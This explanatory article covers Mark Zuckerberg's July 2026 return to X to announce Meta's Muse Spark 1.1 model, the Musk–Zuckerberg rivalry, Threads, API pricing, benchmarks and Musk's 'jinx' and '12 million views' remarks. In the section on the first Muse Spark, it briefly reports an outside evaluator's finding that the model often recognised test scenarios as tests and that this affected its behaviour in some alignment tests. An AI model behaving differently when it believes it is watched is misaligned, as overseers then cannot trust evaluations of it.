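# Mark Zuckerberg's July 2026 return to X to announce Muse Spark 1.1, and Elon Musk's response

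## X, Threads and Zuckerberg's dormant account before July 2026

On 9 July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, announced a new AI model, Muse Spark 1.1, in a post on X, the social network that his rival Elon Musk controls. It was his first post there in three years. Musk replied with one word, "jinx", and reportedly also said that the post had got 12 million views "for free".

Press reports paid much attention to Zuckerberg's choice of platform. The News International's *Zuckerberg breaks 3-year silence on 'X' with surprise return* (2026) reported that he unveiled the model on X "rather than using Meta's own platforms". Axios' *X's enduring gravitational pull*, published later that month, reported that he announced it simultaneously on X and Threads, Meta's competing network. Passing over Threads would have been an admission of its weakness, but posting on both may only mean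 that he wanted more readers.

Developers use Muse Spark 1.1 through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. They pay by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and the price is higher for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. Meta pitched the model as agentic, meaning that it can use software tools to carry out a task of many steps, such as finding a fault in a program, fixing it and running the tests, whereas a plain chatbot would only answer a question about the fault. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, is a separate product.

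### Who owns X

Musk bought the network, then called Twitter, in October 2022 for $44 billion. In the first nine months, he fired half the staff, made users pay for the blue badge that had marked authentic accounts, and capped how many posts people could read (Prakash, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg and Linda Yaccarino are in a war of words*). He renamed it X in July 2023, so older articles say "Twitter" and "tweet".

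In March 2025 Musk's AI company xAI acquired X in an exchange of shares, and in February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI. *Meta员工士气低迷之际，马斯克X平台趁机挖人宣称“零食管够* (2026), published in June by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes X as part of xAI and xAI as part of SpaceX. SpaceX had gone public the week before in the largest initial public offering ever, and its market value had passed Meta's. IT之家 ranked SpaceX sixth in the world by market value and Meta twelfth.

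In July 2026, X's owner was a listed company that had a higher market value than Meta and sold its own family of AI models, Grok. Zuckerberg was announcing his product on a platform that competes with Threads and whose owner's models compete with Muse Spark.

### Threads

Meta launched Threads in 100 countries on 5 July 2023, a day ahead of schedule. It closely copied Twitter's look and function. *Mark Zuckerberg says Elon Musk has blown his chance* (Royle, 2023) reports that the first version allowed posts of up to 500 characters, compared with 280 on Twitter, and that posts could include links, photos and videos of up to five minutes. Meta also planned to let people on Threads interact with users of independent networks such as Mastodon.

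Unlike other would-be replacements such as Bluesky and Mastodon, Threads could draw on the users of Instagram, the photo and video network that Meta already owned. A Threads account was tied to an Instagram account, and people could bring their Instagram followers with them. According to Royle, Bluesky had 375,000 downloads from Apple's app store in the two months after its launch. Zuckerberg said Threads had 10 million sign-ups in seven hours.

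The timing also helped Threads. A few days earlier, Musk had imposed the cap on reading, a "temporary emergency measure" against automated copying of posts, and many Twitter users were seeing error messages. Threads had 30 million sign-ups within a day and passed 100 million on 10 July. Fortune called this the fastest any app had reached that number; ChatGPT had taken two months. But anyone with an Instagram account could quickly create a Threads profile and never open the app again, so the early sign-up totals are a poor measure of how many people stayed.

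When a user asked on Threads whether the app would become bigger than Twitter, Zuckerberg replied that there should be a "public conversations app with 1 billion+ people on it". He wrote that Twitter had had the chance to be that app but "hasn't nailed it". He thought unfriendliness had held Twitter back and promised to keep Threads friendly as it grew. Anyone inclined to see his return to X three years later as a concession could cite these remarks.

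### The account @finkd

Zuckerberg's first Twitter account, @zuck, was private. He had held it since May 2008, according to Newser's *Facebook Founder Unmasked on Twitter* (2009), and hardly used it. Also in 2008, Facebook, as Meta was then called, tried and failed to buy Twitter for $500 million. In February 2009 Zuckerberg opened a public account under the less obvious name @finkd.

The account stayed hidden only until 8 March 2009, when John McCrea, head of marketing at the contacts service Plaxo, was searching Twitter for an old conversation with a Facebook employee and noticed that the employee had written to someone called @finkd. The Next Web's *Exposed. Mark Zuckerberg’s Public Twitter Account* (2009) reported the discovery the same day and added that Facebook had confirmed the account was genuine.

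Five days later, on 13 March 2009, Zuckerberg announced his public Facebook page in his 18th tweet, then stopped posting until 2012, when he wrote his 19th (Popkin, 2012, *SOPA inspires Mark Zuckerberg's first tweet since 2009*). *Zuckerberg breaks Twitter silence* (Glenday, 2012) gives the same date for the last of the early posts.

Zuckerberg posted his 19th tweet on 18 January 2012. Wikipedia, Reddit and others had blacked out their sites that day to protest against two bills in the US Congress, the Stop Online Piracy Act and the Protect IP Act, which opponents saw as a threat to the open internet. Facebook opposed the bills but stayed online. Zuckerberg explained its position in a Facebook post, then tweeted a link to the post with the words "Tell your congressmen you want them to be pro-internet". The Next Web reproduced the tweet with its date. He had not tweeted for almost three years,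 and the account had more than 120,850 followers by then.

In June 2016 an intruder used Zuckerberg's @finkd account to announce that he was "in the LinkedIn database", as Associated Press' *Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg loses control of social media* (2016) reported from screenshots. A count of every message ever posted from the account would therefore include one he didn't write. Hackers had recently circulated a large batch of stolen LinkedIn passwords, though nobody had established that this was how the intruder got in.

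Hours after Threads launched, Zuckerberg posted a picture on Twitter, without text, of two identical Spider-Men pointing at each other, a common internet joke about lookalikes. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg posts first tweet in 11 years* (2023) took it as a playful jab at Musk, which is surely right, though the picture also made fun of Threads for resembling Twitter. Business Insider (2023) recorded 4.2 million views within hours, with Twitter counting each display of the post on a screen as a view. @finkd could therefore already draw a large audience after eleven years of silence.

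In July 2026, Axios described the account as largely dormant since 2009, with one post in 2012 and one in 2023. Business Insider and MobileSyrup support this, both dating the last tweet before the 2023 Spider-Man post to 18 January 2012. Axios did not mention the account's first 18 posts, made in about a month. Including those, Zuckerberg had posted 20 times before July 2026, not counting the intruder's posts or any he may have deleted.

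Reports of his return differ on whether he had been silent for "nearly" or "more than" three years. The answer depends on the date of the Spider-Man post. Embedded copies of the tweet are dated 6 July 2023, but the fact-checking site Snopes places it on the night of 5 July, and both Business Insider and Prakash put it on the Wednesday, which was the 5th. Time zones are the likely explanation, since an evening in the United States is already the next day in Universal Time. They may also explain why MobileSyrup counts 4,187 days between the 2012 and 2023 posts. There are 4,186 days from 18 January 2012 to 5 July 2023, and 4,187 to 6 July.

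The period from 5 July 2023 to 9 July 2026 is three years and four days, or 1,100 days. Using the embedded date instead makes it one day shorter. Either way, "more than three years" is correct, but only by a few days.

Judging by the few posts whose content these reports describe, Zuckerberg used the account between 2009 and 2023 mostly to direct people to his own platforms. The last of the 2009 posts advertised his Facebook page, the 2012 post linked to Facebook, and the 2023 post made fun of Twitter on the day he launched a competitor to it.

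### Musk and Zuckerberg, 2023 to 2026

Musk and Zuckerberg had been on bad terms for some time before Threads. In *Elon Musk mocks Mark Zuckerberg's July 4 video*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) writes that the feud possibly began in 2016, when a SpaceX rocket exploded on its launch pad and destroyed a satellite that Facebook had planned to use for internet service in Africa. The best-known part of the feud began in June 2023, when Musk proposed a cage fight. Zuckerberg, who trains in mixed martial arts, appeared willing.

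Threads launched the following month, while the fight was still supposedly on. Musk first responded that it was "infinitely preferable to be attacked by strangers on Twitter" than to enjoy the false happiness of Instagram. On 6 July, the news site Semafor reported that Twitter was threatening to sue Meta. According to Prakash, Twitter called Threads a "copycat" app and accused Meta of poaching its employees and using its trade secrets. Musk seemed to confirm the grievance when he tweeted, "Competition is fine, cheating is not". A few days later, when Threads had passed 100 million sign-ups, he told Twitter users that they would get more laughs on Twitter than from everything else combined.

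The fight never took place. Zuckerberg called it off, saying Musk would not confirm a date. Musk blamed Zuckerberg, and in May 2024, the day after Zuckerberg's 40th birthday, he was still writing that he had offered to fight "any place, any time, any rules" and had received no reply.

That July Zuckerberg published a video of himself in a tuxedo on a hydrofoil board, holding a beer and an American flag. Musk commented on X, "May he continue to have fun on his yachts. I prefer to work." The comment was typical of his remarks about Zuckerberg, which were short, condescending and written for his own followers. Musk kept making such remarks on X between July 2023 and July 2026, but Zuckerberg did not answer them there, as his account, @finkd, posted nothing in those three years.

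In private they got on better, at least for a while. Techdirt's *Weeks After Denouncing Government Censorship On Rogan, Zuckerberg Texted Elon Musk* (2026) reproduced a text message that Zuckerberg sent Musk on 3 February 2025, when Musk was running DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Zuckerberg wrote that DOGE seemed to be making progress and that he had put Meta's teams "on alert" to take down posts that threatened its staff or exposed their personal details. He ended, "Let me know if there's anything else I can do to help."

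Techdirt's editor, Mike Masnick, is scathing about what he sees as hypocrisy. Twenty-four days earlier, Zuckerberg had complained at length on Joe Rogan's podcast about government pressure to remove content, and now he was offering a senior official removals that nobody had asked for. Masnick also objects to the word "doxxing" for what he regards as ordinary reporting of public employees' names. The message does show that the relationship between Zuckerberg and Musk went beyond public insults. It is harder to tell how friendly the message was, because Musk had influence with the president at the time and many chief executives were being helpful to him.

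Relations between the companies were less cordial by June 2026. Meta had laid off about 8,000 people in May, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and had moved about 7,000 others into a new AI division, where they wrote coding puzzles and other training data. Since April it had also been recording its American employees' keystrokes and clicks to train AI agents. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been" and offered remedies that included a bigger snack budget.

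Nikita Bier, X's head of product, had sold tbh, a social network for high-school students, to Facebook in 2017. In a post addressed to "neglected" Meta employees, he advertised engineering jobs at X and promised to match or exceed any snack budget. According to IT之家, applicants were to write "snacks" on the form, and salaries ran from $180,000 to $440,000. Free Press Journal's *X's Nikita Bier Poaches Distraught Meta 'Data Engineers', Offers Exceeding Snack Budgets* described the post as closer to "calculated trolling" than to a casual joke. It was presumably also a real recruiting pitch.

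Bier was X's head of product. His snack post came about three weeks before Zuckerberg returned to X to announce Muse Spark 1.1. In July, Bier publicly explained how X had changed its ranking of posts to improve what people saw. He left in August 2026, a year after joining (Bell, 2026, *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining*).

### The first Muse Spark

Meta had announced the first Muse Spark only three months earlier, on 8 April 2026, and Zuckerberg had handled that announcement differently. The model was important to Meta because its previous one, Llama 4, had flopped in April 2025. The company had made matters worse by publishing test scores from specially tuned versions of Llama 4 that the public could not use, as it later admitted. Two months after releasing Llama 4, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired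 its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Muse Spark was the unit's first model.

*Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) gives the fullest account of the launch. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in steps and can change its approach before it answers. It took in text and images, could use software tools, and had a mode in which several subordinate copies worked on parts of a question in parallel. Meta described it as small and fast, the first in a series of increasingly large models, and said that it matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

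By Meta's own figures, Muse Spark was competitive with the best models of that spring but did not lead overall. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, compared with 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and just under 93% for the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On HealthBench Hard, a test of medical answers, it had the top score, 42.8%. After the Llama 4 affair, Kahn cautioned that outsiders still had to check the numbers. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised test scenarios as tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta found early evidence that this affected the model's behaviour in a small subset of its alignment tests, but decided that it was no reason to hold back the release.

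When Meta launched Muse Spark in April, it conceded that the model had "current performance gaps" in coding and long agentic tasks, the uses professional developers pay most for. Those developers also could not buy access, because Meta offered the API only as a "private preview" to partners it selected. Meta's earlier models had been open-weight, so anyone could download them and run them on their own machines, but Muse Spark was closed. It ran in the Meta AI app and on the company's website, with WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger to follow. Kahn called it primarily an in-house tool. Nearly all its users would be people who already used a Meta product.

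Zuckerberg wrote about Muse Spark on Threads and said the Muse family would include new open-source models in future. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes the post and notes that Muse Spark would draw on what people publish on Instagram, Facebook and Threads, much as Grok draws on X. Both owners also use their social networks to publicise their models.

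Axios' count of Zuckerberg's X posts rules out one in April, so he must not have used @finkd to announce the first Muse Spark. If he announced version 1.1 on Threads too, as Axios reports, his use of Threads did not change between April and July. In July, when Meta first had a paid API to sell to outside developers, he also posted on X.

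## The announcement of 9 July 2026

Zuckerberg announced Muse Spark 1.1 on X in a thread, a series of posts linked as replies. The first post went up at 10:00:07 a.m. New York time (14:00:07 Universal Time) on 9 July 2026. This time comes from the post's identification number, since X gives every post a number that contains the time of its creation. The News International embedded two of the posts in its article, and the first has the number 2075218444056707458. Dividing that by 4,194,304 (2 to the power of 22) gives 494,770,632,757, the number of milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010 from which X counts.

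The second embedded post followed 0.31 seconds later, so Zuckerberg or someone on his staff had evidently written the thread beforehand. Posting so close to the hour also suggests a planned release.

### The posts

iPhone in Canada's *Mark Zuckerberg Returned to X After 3 Years* quotes three posts. In the first, Zuckerberg described the new release as "a strong agentic and coding model at a very low price". He said it was available in Meta AI, the company's chatbot, and through the new Meta Model API. Chatbot users got it free, in a "Thinking" mode, and developers paid.

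Zuckerberg began with coding and long agentic tasks, which Meta had conceded in April were weaknesses of its earlier model. Wang, the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, called both "priority areas" in an interview for Axios' *Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version* (2026).

In the second post Zuckerberg said the model was "strongest at agentic performance, tool use, and computer use", a list that does not include coding. Tool use means that the model calls on other software, such as a search engine or a calendar, and uses the results. Computer use means that it operates a desktop, a phone or a browser through the same screens and buttons a person would use. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), the company trained the model to write a short program when automation is faster and to click when clicking is simpler. In one of Meta's demonstrations, the model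 starts with a smartphone video of an object, picks out usable photographs, identifies the product and fills in a listing on Facebook Marketplace.

Zuckerberg also wrote that the model could hand parts of a job to sub-agents, copies of itself that work in parallel. The first Muse Spark could do this in one of its modes. The main agent gathers the background, makes a plan and distributes the work, and a sub-agent that gets stuck is supposed to refer the problem back. Meta uses sub-agents mainly for speed.

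The same post mentions a context window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. A context window is the amount of material a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, any files it has opened and the record of its own earlier steps. Handy AI's *Model Drop*, a newsletter review of the release, puts the first Muse Spark's context window at about 260,000 tokens, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

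Long tasks fill the context window quickly. A model looking for a fault in a large program adds every file it reads, every command it runs and every error message to the record. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.1 to compact the record when the window is full, replacing older material with a shorter version meant to keep the steps the model will need later. Buyers can't judge from the size of the window whether it keeps the right ones.

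The third post was about the Meta Model API. Zuckerberg wrote that developers could build with Muse Spark "for the first time" and that Meta was focusing on "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost". Multimodal models handle more than text. According to Handy AI, Muse Spark accepted images, video, audio and PDF files but answered only in text.

"For the first time" was true of developers in general, but a few chosen partners had been testing the API since April. Meta's announcement includes praise from the chief executives of two of them, the coding-tool companies Replit and Cline, and from an executive at a third, the file-storage company Box. Varghese and Paul reported for Reuters that the public preview was open only to developers in the United States. Meta has since advertised "expanded global access" on its developer site.

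iPhone in Canada goes further than Zuckerberg did and reports that Meta had never before let outside developers connect directly to one of its models. That is too strong, since Meta had opened a limited free preview of an API for its Llama models in April 2025. What it had not done before was charge.

Wang explained more of the commercial reasoning than Zuckerberg did in his posts. He told Heath (2026), in *Why Meta is selling AI models now*, that Meta regarded the API as a real business and that even a small share of the demand for tokens could be meaningful to a company of Meta's size. The API also works with OpenAI's software kit, so developers who already use OpenAI's models can switch an existing program to Meta's without rewriting most of it.

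### X and Threads

Zuckerberg announced the model on both X and Threads, and Axios reported later in July that he had done so simultaneously. Handy AI quotes the pitch "straight from Zuckerberg's Threads post" as "a strong agentic and coding model at a very low price", the same words that iPhone in Canada quotes from the first post on X.

Handy AI may have seen the post on X and named the wrong network. But Axios names both networks, and its article was about why executives use X, so a Threads post was a complication the writer had no reason to invent. Zuckerberg had also announced the April model on Threads, so posting there in July would have been his normal practice.

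Axios gives no clock time for the Threads post, and "simultaneously" could cover a gap of a few minutes in either direction. Such a gap would matter to a claim that Zuckerberg gave X the news first, but not to the claim that he passed Threads over.

X was one outlet in a fairly ordinary product launch. Meta published a long announcement on its own website the same day and put the model into its own chatbot, although The News International had Zuckerberg choosing X over "Meta's own platforms". Heath spoke to Wang by telephone before the release, and Zuckerberg gave an interview to Bloomberg.

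The mistake is understandable. The News International published its article about nine and a half hours after the thread was posted, and embedded the X posts. Zuckerberg's return to X after three years was more newsworthy than a post on Threads, which he owns. Varghese and Paul quoted the third post and credited it to X. So did Weiss (2026) in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, a Fortune article published less than three hours after the thread. Someone who read only these reports would not have known that there was a Threads post.

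Adding X as a second channel did not mean that Meta had given up on its first. Zuckerberg later explained why he added it.

### The price

Zuckerberg wrote "very low price" and "very low cost" in the thread, but the passages the press quoted contain no figure. Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $4.25 per million output tokens, which it generates. New customers got $20 in free credit.

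The obvious comparison was with Grok 4.5, which Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, had released on 8 July, the day before Zuckerberg's thread. SpaceXAI had also presented its model as far cheaper than the competition. This was the background to Musk's "jinx". iPhone in Canada gives Grok 4.5's prices as $2 for input and $6 for output, so Meta's were 37.5% and 29% lower, respectively.

Suppose a developer asks a model to find and fix a bug in a large program. The model reads a million tokens of code and error messages and writes 200,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and corrections. On Muse Spark 1.1, the reading costs $1.25 and the writing costs $0.85 (0.2 million tokens at $4.25 per million), for a total of $2.10.

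| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | $1.25 | $4.25 | $2.10 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $3.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $10.00 |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 are the rates Anthropic set for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They are consistent with Handy AI's remark that Muse Spark 1.1 cost a quarter as much as Opus 4.8.

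These prices also fit what Zuckerberg told Bloomberg. According to Quartz (2026), he said Meta charged roughly 25% of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. Meta's input price was 25% of Opus 4.8's, and its output price was 17%, somewhat lower than his figure. But the percentage depends heavily on which models count as comparable. Varghese and Paul point out that Muse Spark 1.1 cost more than the two companies' budget models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and less than Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6.

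The table assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens for the job, but in practice they differ. If Muse Spark 1.1 reasoned at greater length or had to retry after mistakes, some of the saving would disappear. At these prices, it would cost as much as Grok 4.5 if it used about one and a half times as many tokens, and as much as Opus 4.8 if it used nearly five times as many.

A discount for repeated input, however, lowers the bill. Agents typically send the whole record of a task back to the model at each step, so the model has already processed most of its input. Meta charged $0.15 per million tokens for such "cached" input. If 900,000 of the million input tokens in the example were cached, the bill would fall from $2.10 to $1.11. Other providers may offer similar discounts, so this does not necessarily widen Muse Spark 1.1's price lead.

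### How good the model was

iPhone in Canada reported comments on early test results from a staff member at Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. The staff member, named only as Rayan, was most surprised by the price. He found that Muse Spark 1.1 cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and less than running a freely downloadable model on one's own computers. That is a much bigger saving than Zuckerberg's 25%, but Zuckerberg was comparing it with Opus 4.8, a less powerful Anthropic model than Fable.

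Rayan also found that the model coded much better than the first Muse Spark and ran noticeably faster than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. He thought Meta was underselling it by calling it a minor release.

Muse Spark 1.1 overtook Grok 4.5 on a Vals AI test of legal work after Grok 4.5 had been in first place for about a day, the interval between the two models' releases. iPhone in Canada doesn't report either model's score, so the lead may have been large or small. Rayan concluded that no model was now best at everything and that customers should choose one for each job.

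Meta's published figures, collected by Handy AI, support the order of strengths in Zuckerberg's second post. On JobBench, a test of multi-step work that requires several tools, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 54.7, against 48.4 for Opus 4.8 and 38.3 for GPT-5.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 62.1 with tools, and Opus 4.8 scored 57.9.

Its coding results were weaker. It scored 61.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can repair faults in real software, compared with 69.2 for Opus 4.8. On DeepSWE, another coding test, it came third with 53.3, behind GPT-5.5 with 67.0 and Opus 4.8 with 59.0. Developers who didn't mind the price still had better coding models to choose from. But the first Muse Spark scored 10.0 on DeepSWE, so "strong" is a fair word for the improvement.

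More capable models than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were on sale. Weiss noted that Meta had not compared Muse Spark 1.1 with the latest releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the model ranked below GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on one public coding leaderboard. Zuckerberg called the model strong and cheap but did not claim it was the best.

A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News soon alleged that Meta had run Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on six processor cores when the rules allow four. Extra processing power can help a model finish slow tasks within the time limit. People were bound to scrutinize Meta's numbers after the specially tuned Llama 4 results of 2025, and the company had not replied when Handy AI wrote about the allegation. Even with the alleged advantage, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 80.0 on the test, behind Opus 4.8 at 82.7 and GPT-5.5 at 83.4.

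Meta has since replaced the model twice. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), dated 2 September, compares the new version with Muse Spark 1.2, so 1.1 was the newest version for less than eight weeks. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Wang called version 1.3 "very competitive with frontier models" and said its improvements would help with personal agents. The menu on Meta's developer site lists Muse Spark 1.3 and no earlier version. Even in July, Meta was treating 1.1 as an interim step because it was already training a much larger model, code-named Watermelon.

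### The press and the share price

The larger news organisations mostly treated the launch as a business story. Varghese and Paul of Reuters led with Meta starting to charge for a model, which put it in direct competition with Anthropic and OpenAI. They quoted the post on X without remarking on where it had appeared. They quoted Shay Boloor, a strategist at Futurum Equities, who thought Meta might at last have a clear way to earn money from its models if Muse Spark 1.1 really could compete on coding. Quartz covered the launch in the same way. Semafor was less enthusiastic and recalled that Meta had followed other companies' inventions before, with Reels after TikTok and Threads after Twitter.

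Other outlets led with Zuckerberg's return to X, though *Zuckerberg returns to X after 3 years to announce Muse Spark 1.1* (Sunil, 2026) is mostly about the model and its price. The News International called the thread a "high-stakes competitive play".

Meta and SpaceXAI were certainly competing on price, but Zuckerberg's return to X can't have caused that competition. SpaceXAI had set the price of Grok 4.5 before he posted, and Meta would have undercut it by the same amount had he announced the model only on Threads. iPhone in Canada's headline nevertheless said that his return had "sparked" a price war with Musk. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the phrase more aptly to describe Meta's move to selling closed models cheaply after years of giving Llama away. Even so, a price war normally also requires rivals to cut their prices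 in reply.

Semafor reports that Zuckerberg called the price "very aggressive and attractive" in his Bloomberg interview, while Quartz attributes the same words to Wang, speaking to CNBC. Both men may have used a prepared phrase, or one of the outlets may have misattributed the quote.

Meta's share price on 9 July cannot be used to measure the effect of posting on X, because investors had all of this information at once. The thread went up half an hour after the New York stock market opened. A trader who bought Meta shares that morning could have been reacting to the model, its price or the prospect of a new source of revenue, and could have learned of them from Meta's website, Threads or a news service without opening X.

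Trading over the whole week is even harder to interpret. Meta had released Muse Image, a picture generator, that Tuesday, and many Instagram users were furious that it let people alter photos from others' public accounts without asking them. OpenAI and SpaceXAI also released new models that week.

Showing that the choice of platform affected investors would require two announcements that differed only in where Zuckerberg posted them. The closest comparison is his April announcement of the first Muse Spark, which he made on Threads and not on X. But Meta had a paid product to offer developers in July and not in April, so any difference in how investors responded could just as well be due to that.

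## Musk's replies and the 12 million views

Musk first replied to Zuckerberg's post with one word, "jinx". In the children's game, when two people say the same thing at the same time, the first to call "jinx" wins. In some versions, the loser must keep quiet until somebody says his name. That rule would make the reply a joke about Zuckerberg's three years of silence on X, which had just ended, though Musk may not have had that rule in mind.

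Benzinga's *Mark Zuckerberg Posted on Elon Musk's X for the First Time* called the reply "likely a nod" to Grok 4.5, which Musk's company had launched the day before. That is the most natural reading, because the two companies were making much the same sales pitch. iPhone in Canada also took the reply as a comment on the timing. The game requires both players to speak at once, but Musk's company had launched its model first, so he may also have been pointing that out.

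"Jinx" can also mean a curse or a person who brings bad luck, so Musk could have been wishing the new model ill, but nothing else he reportedly wrote that day suggests that he was.

Musk could also have been hinting that Meta had copied him. Twitter had made a similar complaint in 2023, when it called Threads a "copycat" app. The accusation would have been weak, because Meta's partners had been testing its API since April and no company trains and tests a model overnight. Meta could have changed only the price in a day, and none of the reports suggests that it did.

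Musk did not explain "jinx", which was mild compared with his earlier comments about Zuckerberg. *Meta新王牌模型爆冲性价比* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reproduced the reply and said only that Musk had come to join in the fun. The article appeared at 2:36 a.m. New York time on 10 July, so Musk had replied within about sixteen and a half hours of the thread.

### Bier's offer

Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, also replied to Zuckerberg: "Hello Mark, would you like me to enable Creator Monetization on your account". Benzinga read this as a joke about Zuckerberg's long absence. It is also a joke about money, because Creator Monetization pays people whose posts attract large audiences, and Zuckerberg is one of the richest men in the world and had once bought Bier's company. Bier left the job in August but stayed on as an adviser (Hutchinson, 2026, *Head of Product at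 X steps down*).

Payment rates that Fortune (2024) collected in January 2024 suggest what Zuckerberg might have earned by accepting. The YouTube star MrBeast (Jimmy Donaldson) had just said that X paid him $263,000 for a video with 156 million views, or about $1.69 per thousand. Charlie Light, who runs X accounts for businesses, told Fortune that his clients' posts earned between 3 and 10 cents per thousand views. A creator named Lacy had received $102.57 for 30 million views, or about a third of a cent per thousand.

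Light was certain that X had intervened to give Donaldson a good payout. Either way, Light's own figures are a better guide here, because his clients mostly posted text, as Zuckerberg did, while Donaldson posted a long video. For 12 million views, Zuckerberg would have earned between $360 and $1,200 at Light's rates, or $41 at Lacy's. X has changed its payment formula since then, so these are only rough guesses at what Bier was offering.

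### The "for free" remark

The source for Musk's second remark is IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Announces New AI Model on X, Not Threads* (2026). Its headline attributes to Musk the claim that the announcement "reached 12M views 'for free'", with only the last two words in quotation marks. No dated post by Musk containing those words has turned up, so his exact wording is too uncertain to base an argument on.

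Musk must have made the remark about the 12 million views before 11:12 a.m. London time on 10 July, when IBTimes UK published its article, a little over twenty hours after Zuckerberg's thread went up. He probably made it after "jinx", since 12 million views take time to build up. Benzinga, iPhone in Canada and 智东西 all report "jinx", but none of them mentions the views. 智东西 may have published too early to include them, as its article came out more than three and a half hours before the IBTimes UK one.

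IBTimes UK wrote that Musk seized on Zuckerberg's decision to use X with "a sarcastic one-line response". That description fits the remark about views better than "jinx", which has nothing to do with the choice of platform. The article also says users were asking why Zuckerberg had used X for a product launch, and according to its subheading, Musk said X gives chief executives greater reach for such launches. He may therefore have been replying to one of those users, or to a post about the question, rather than to Zuckerberg. This is a guess based on a headline, a subheading and one sentence.

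The article's summary of Musk's views may also be unreliable. It says Zuckerberg bypassed Threads, but Axios reported that he posted on both networks. A writer who believed Zuckerberg had snubbed his own platform might well have read a general boast about X into whatever Musk wrote.

Musk's figure is plausible. Zuckerberg's Spider-Man picture drew 4.2 million views within hours in 2023, also after a long silence, and X displays a view count under every post, so anyone could have checked the figure at the time. Musk's claim can be tested if it means only that the announcement had about 12 million views within a day and that Meta did not pay for them.

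### What X counts as a view

X counts a view when a logged-in user sees a post, whether in the main feed, in search results or on the author's profile. The user doesn't have to follow the author, click on anything or stop scrolling. Views by the author also count. Someone who sees the post on a laptop and again on a phone adds two views.

The 12 million views came from fewer than 12 million people. If the average viewer saw the post twice, for example, there were 6 million viewers. X has the exact number but does not display it. Repeat views were probably common, because a post that people are arguing about reappears in a user's feed whenever someone they follow reposts it or replies to it.

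The view count also includes people who scrolled past Zuckerberg's first post without reading it. Each of them added one view, the same as a programmer who read the whole thread and then signed up for the API.

X counts views for each post in a thread separately, so a person who reads three posts adds one view to each. If the 12 million figure is the total for the whole thread, the first post had fewer views than that. The IBTimes UK headline uses only "it", which could mean the first post or the whole announcement.

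Musk has used combined totals before. TweakTown's *Elon Musk and Donald Trump interview combined views hit 1 billion* covers his live audio conversation with Trump on X in August 2024. The number of listeners reached around 1 million, but Musk afterwards publicised a figure of 1 billion "combined views", about a thousand times as many. That figure included views of posts about the conversation that people came across in their feeds, whereas the listeners had chosen to open the broadcast. A reader who saw only the larger figure would have greatly overestimated how many people had listened.

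One tracker similarly combined the views of 54 posts related to Zuckerberg's announcement, which totaled 1.3 million in roughly the first hour. How many of those views were of Zuckerberg's own post is unclear from this total. Other people also wrote about the launch that day, including Meta's Alexandr Wang, who posted on X that the model was comparable with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on several tests of agents.

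If Musk's figure of 12 million was right, the announcement averaged at least 590,000 views an hour up to the time of the British article. Even if all 1.3 million early views were of Zuckerberg's post, 10.7 million, or 89% of the total, came after the first hour. Most of the audience therefore saw the post after it had become a talking point, and perhaps after Musk had replied to it.

That last possibility matters because Musk has the largest following on X, more than 200 million accounts. When X shows people a reply in their feed, it normally shows the original post above it. Anyone who saw Musk's "jinx" this way would also have been counted as a viewer of Zuckerberg's announcement. Musk therefore probably added to the audience he was boasting about, though nobody outside X can say how many of the 12 million views came from his reply.

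### What the views would have cost

Advertisers usually compare prices by the cost per thousand views. One can estimate the value of Zuckerberg's unpaid views by multiplying their number, in thousands, by what advertisers pay per thousand.

A suitable price comes from a 2024 estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued the year before. The group estimated that the 17.1 billion views of Musk's political posts on that year's American election would have cost $24 million as political advertising on X. That works out to about $1.40 per thousand views.

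At that price, Zuckerberg's 12 million views were worth about $17,000.

This $17,000 is a very small sum for Meta. It equals the list-price value of the $20 welcome credits for 850 developers signing up for the API, or the revenue from about 8,000 of the $2.10 bug-fixing jobs in the earlier example.

The price is two years older than the post and was for political advertising in an election season. X sells most of its advertising by auction, so it has no list price for July 2026 to use instead. What an advertiser pays depends on the country, the audience and the competing bids. The $5 and $10 rates below are assumptions used to show how much the result could change, not prices X is known to have charged.

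| Rate | Per thousand views | 12 million views |
|---|---|---|
| Political advertising on X, 2024 | $1.40 | $17,000 |
| Assumed higher price | $5.00 | $60,000 |
| Assumed price for a specialist audience | $10.00 | $120,000 |

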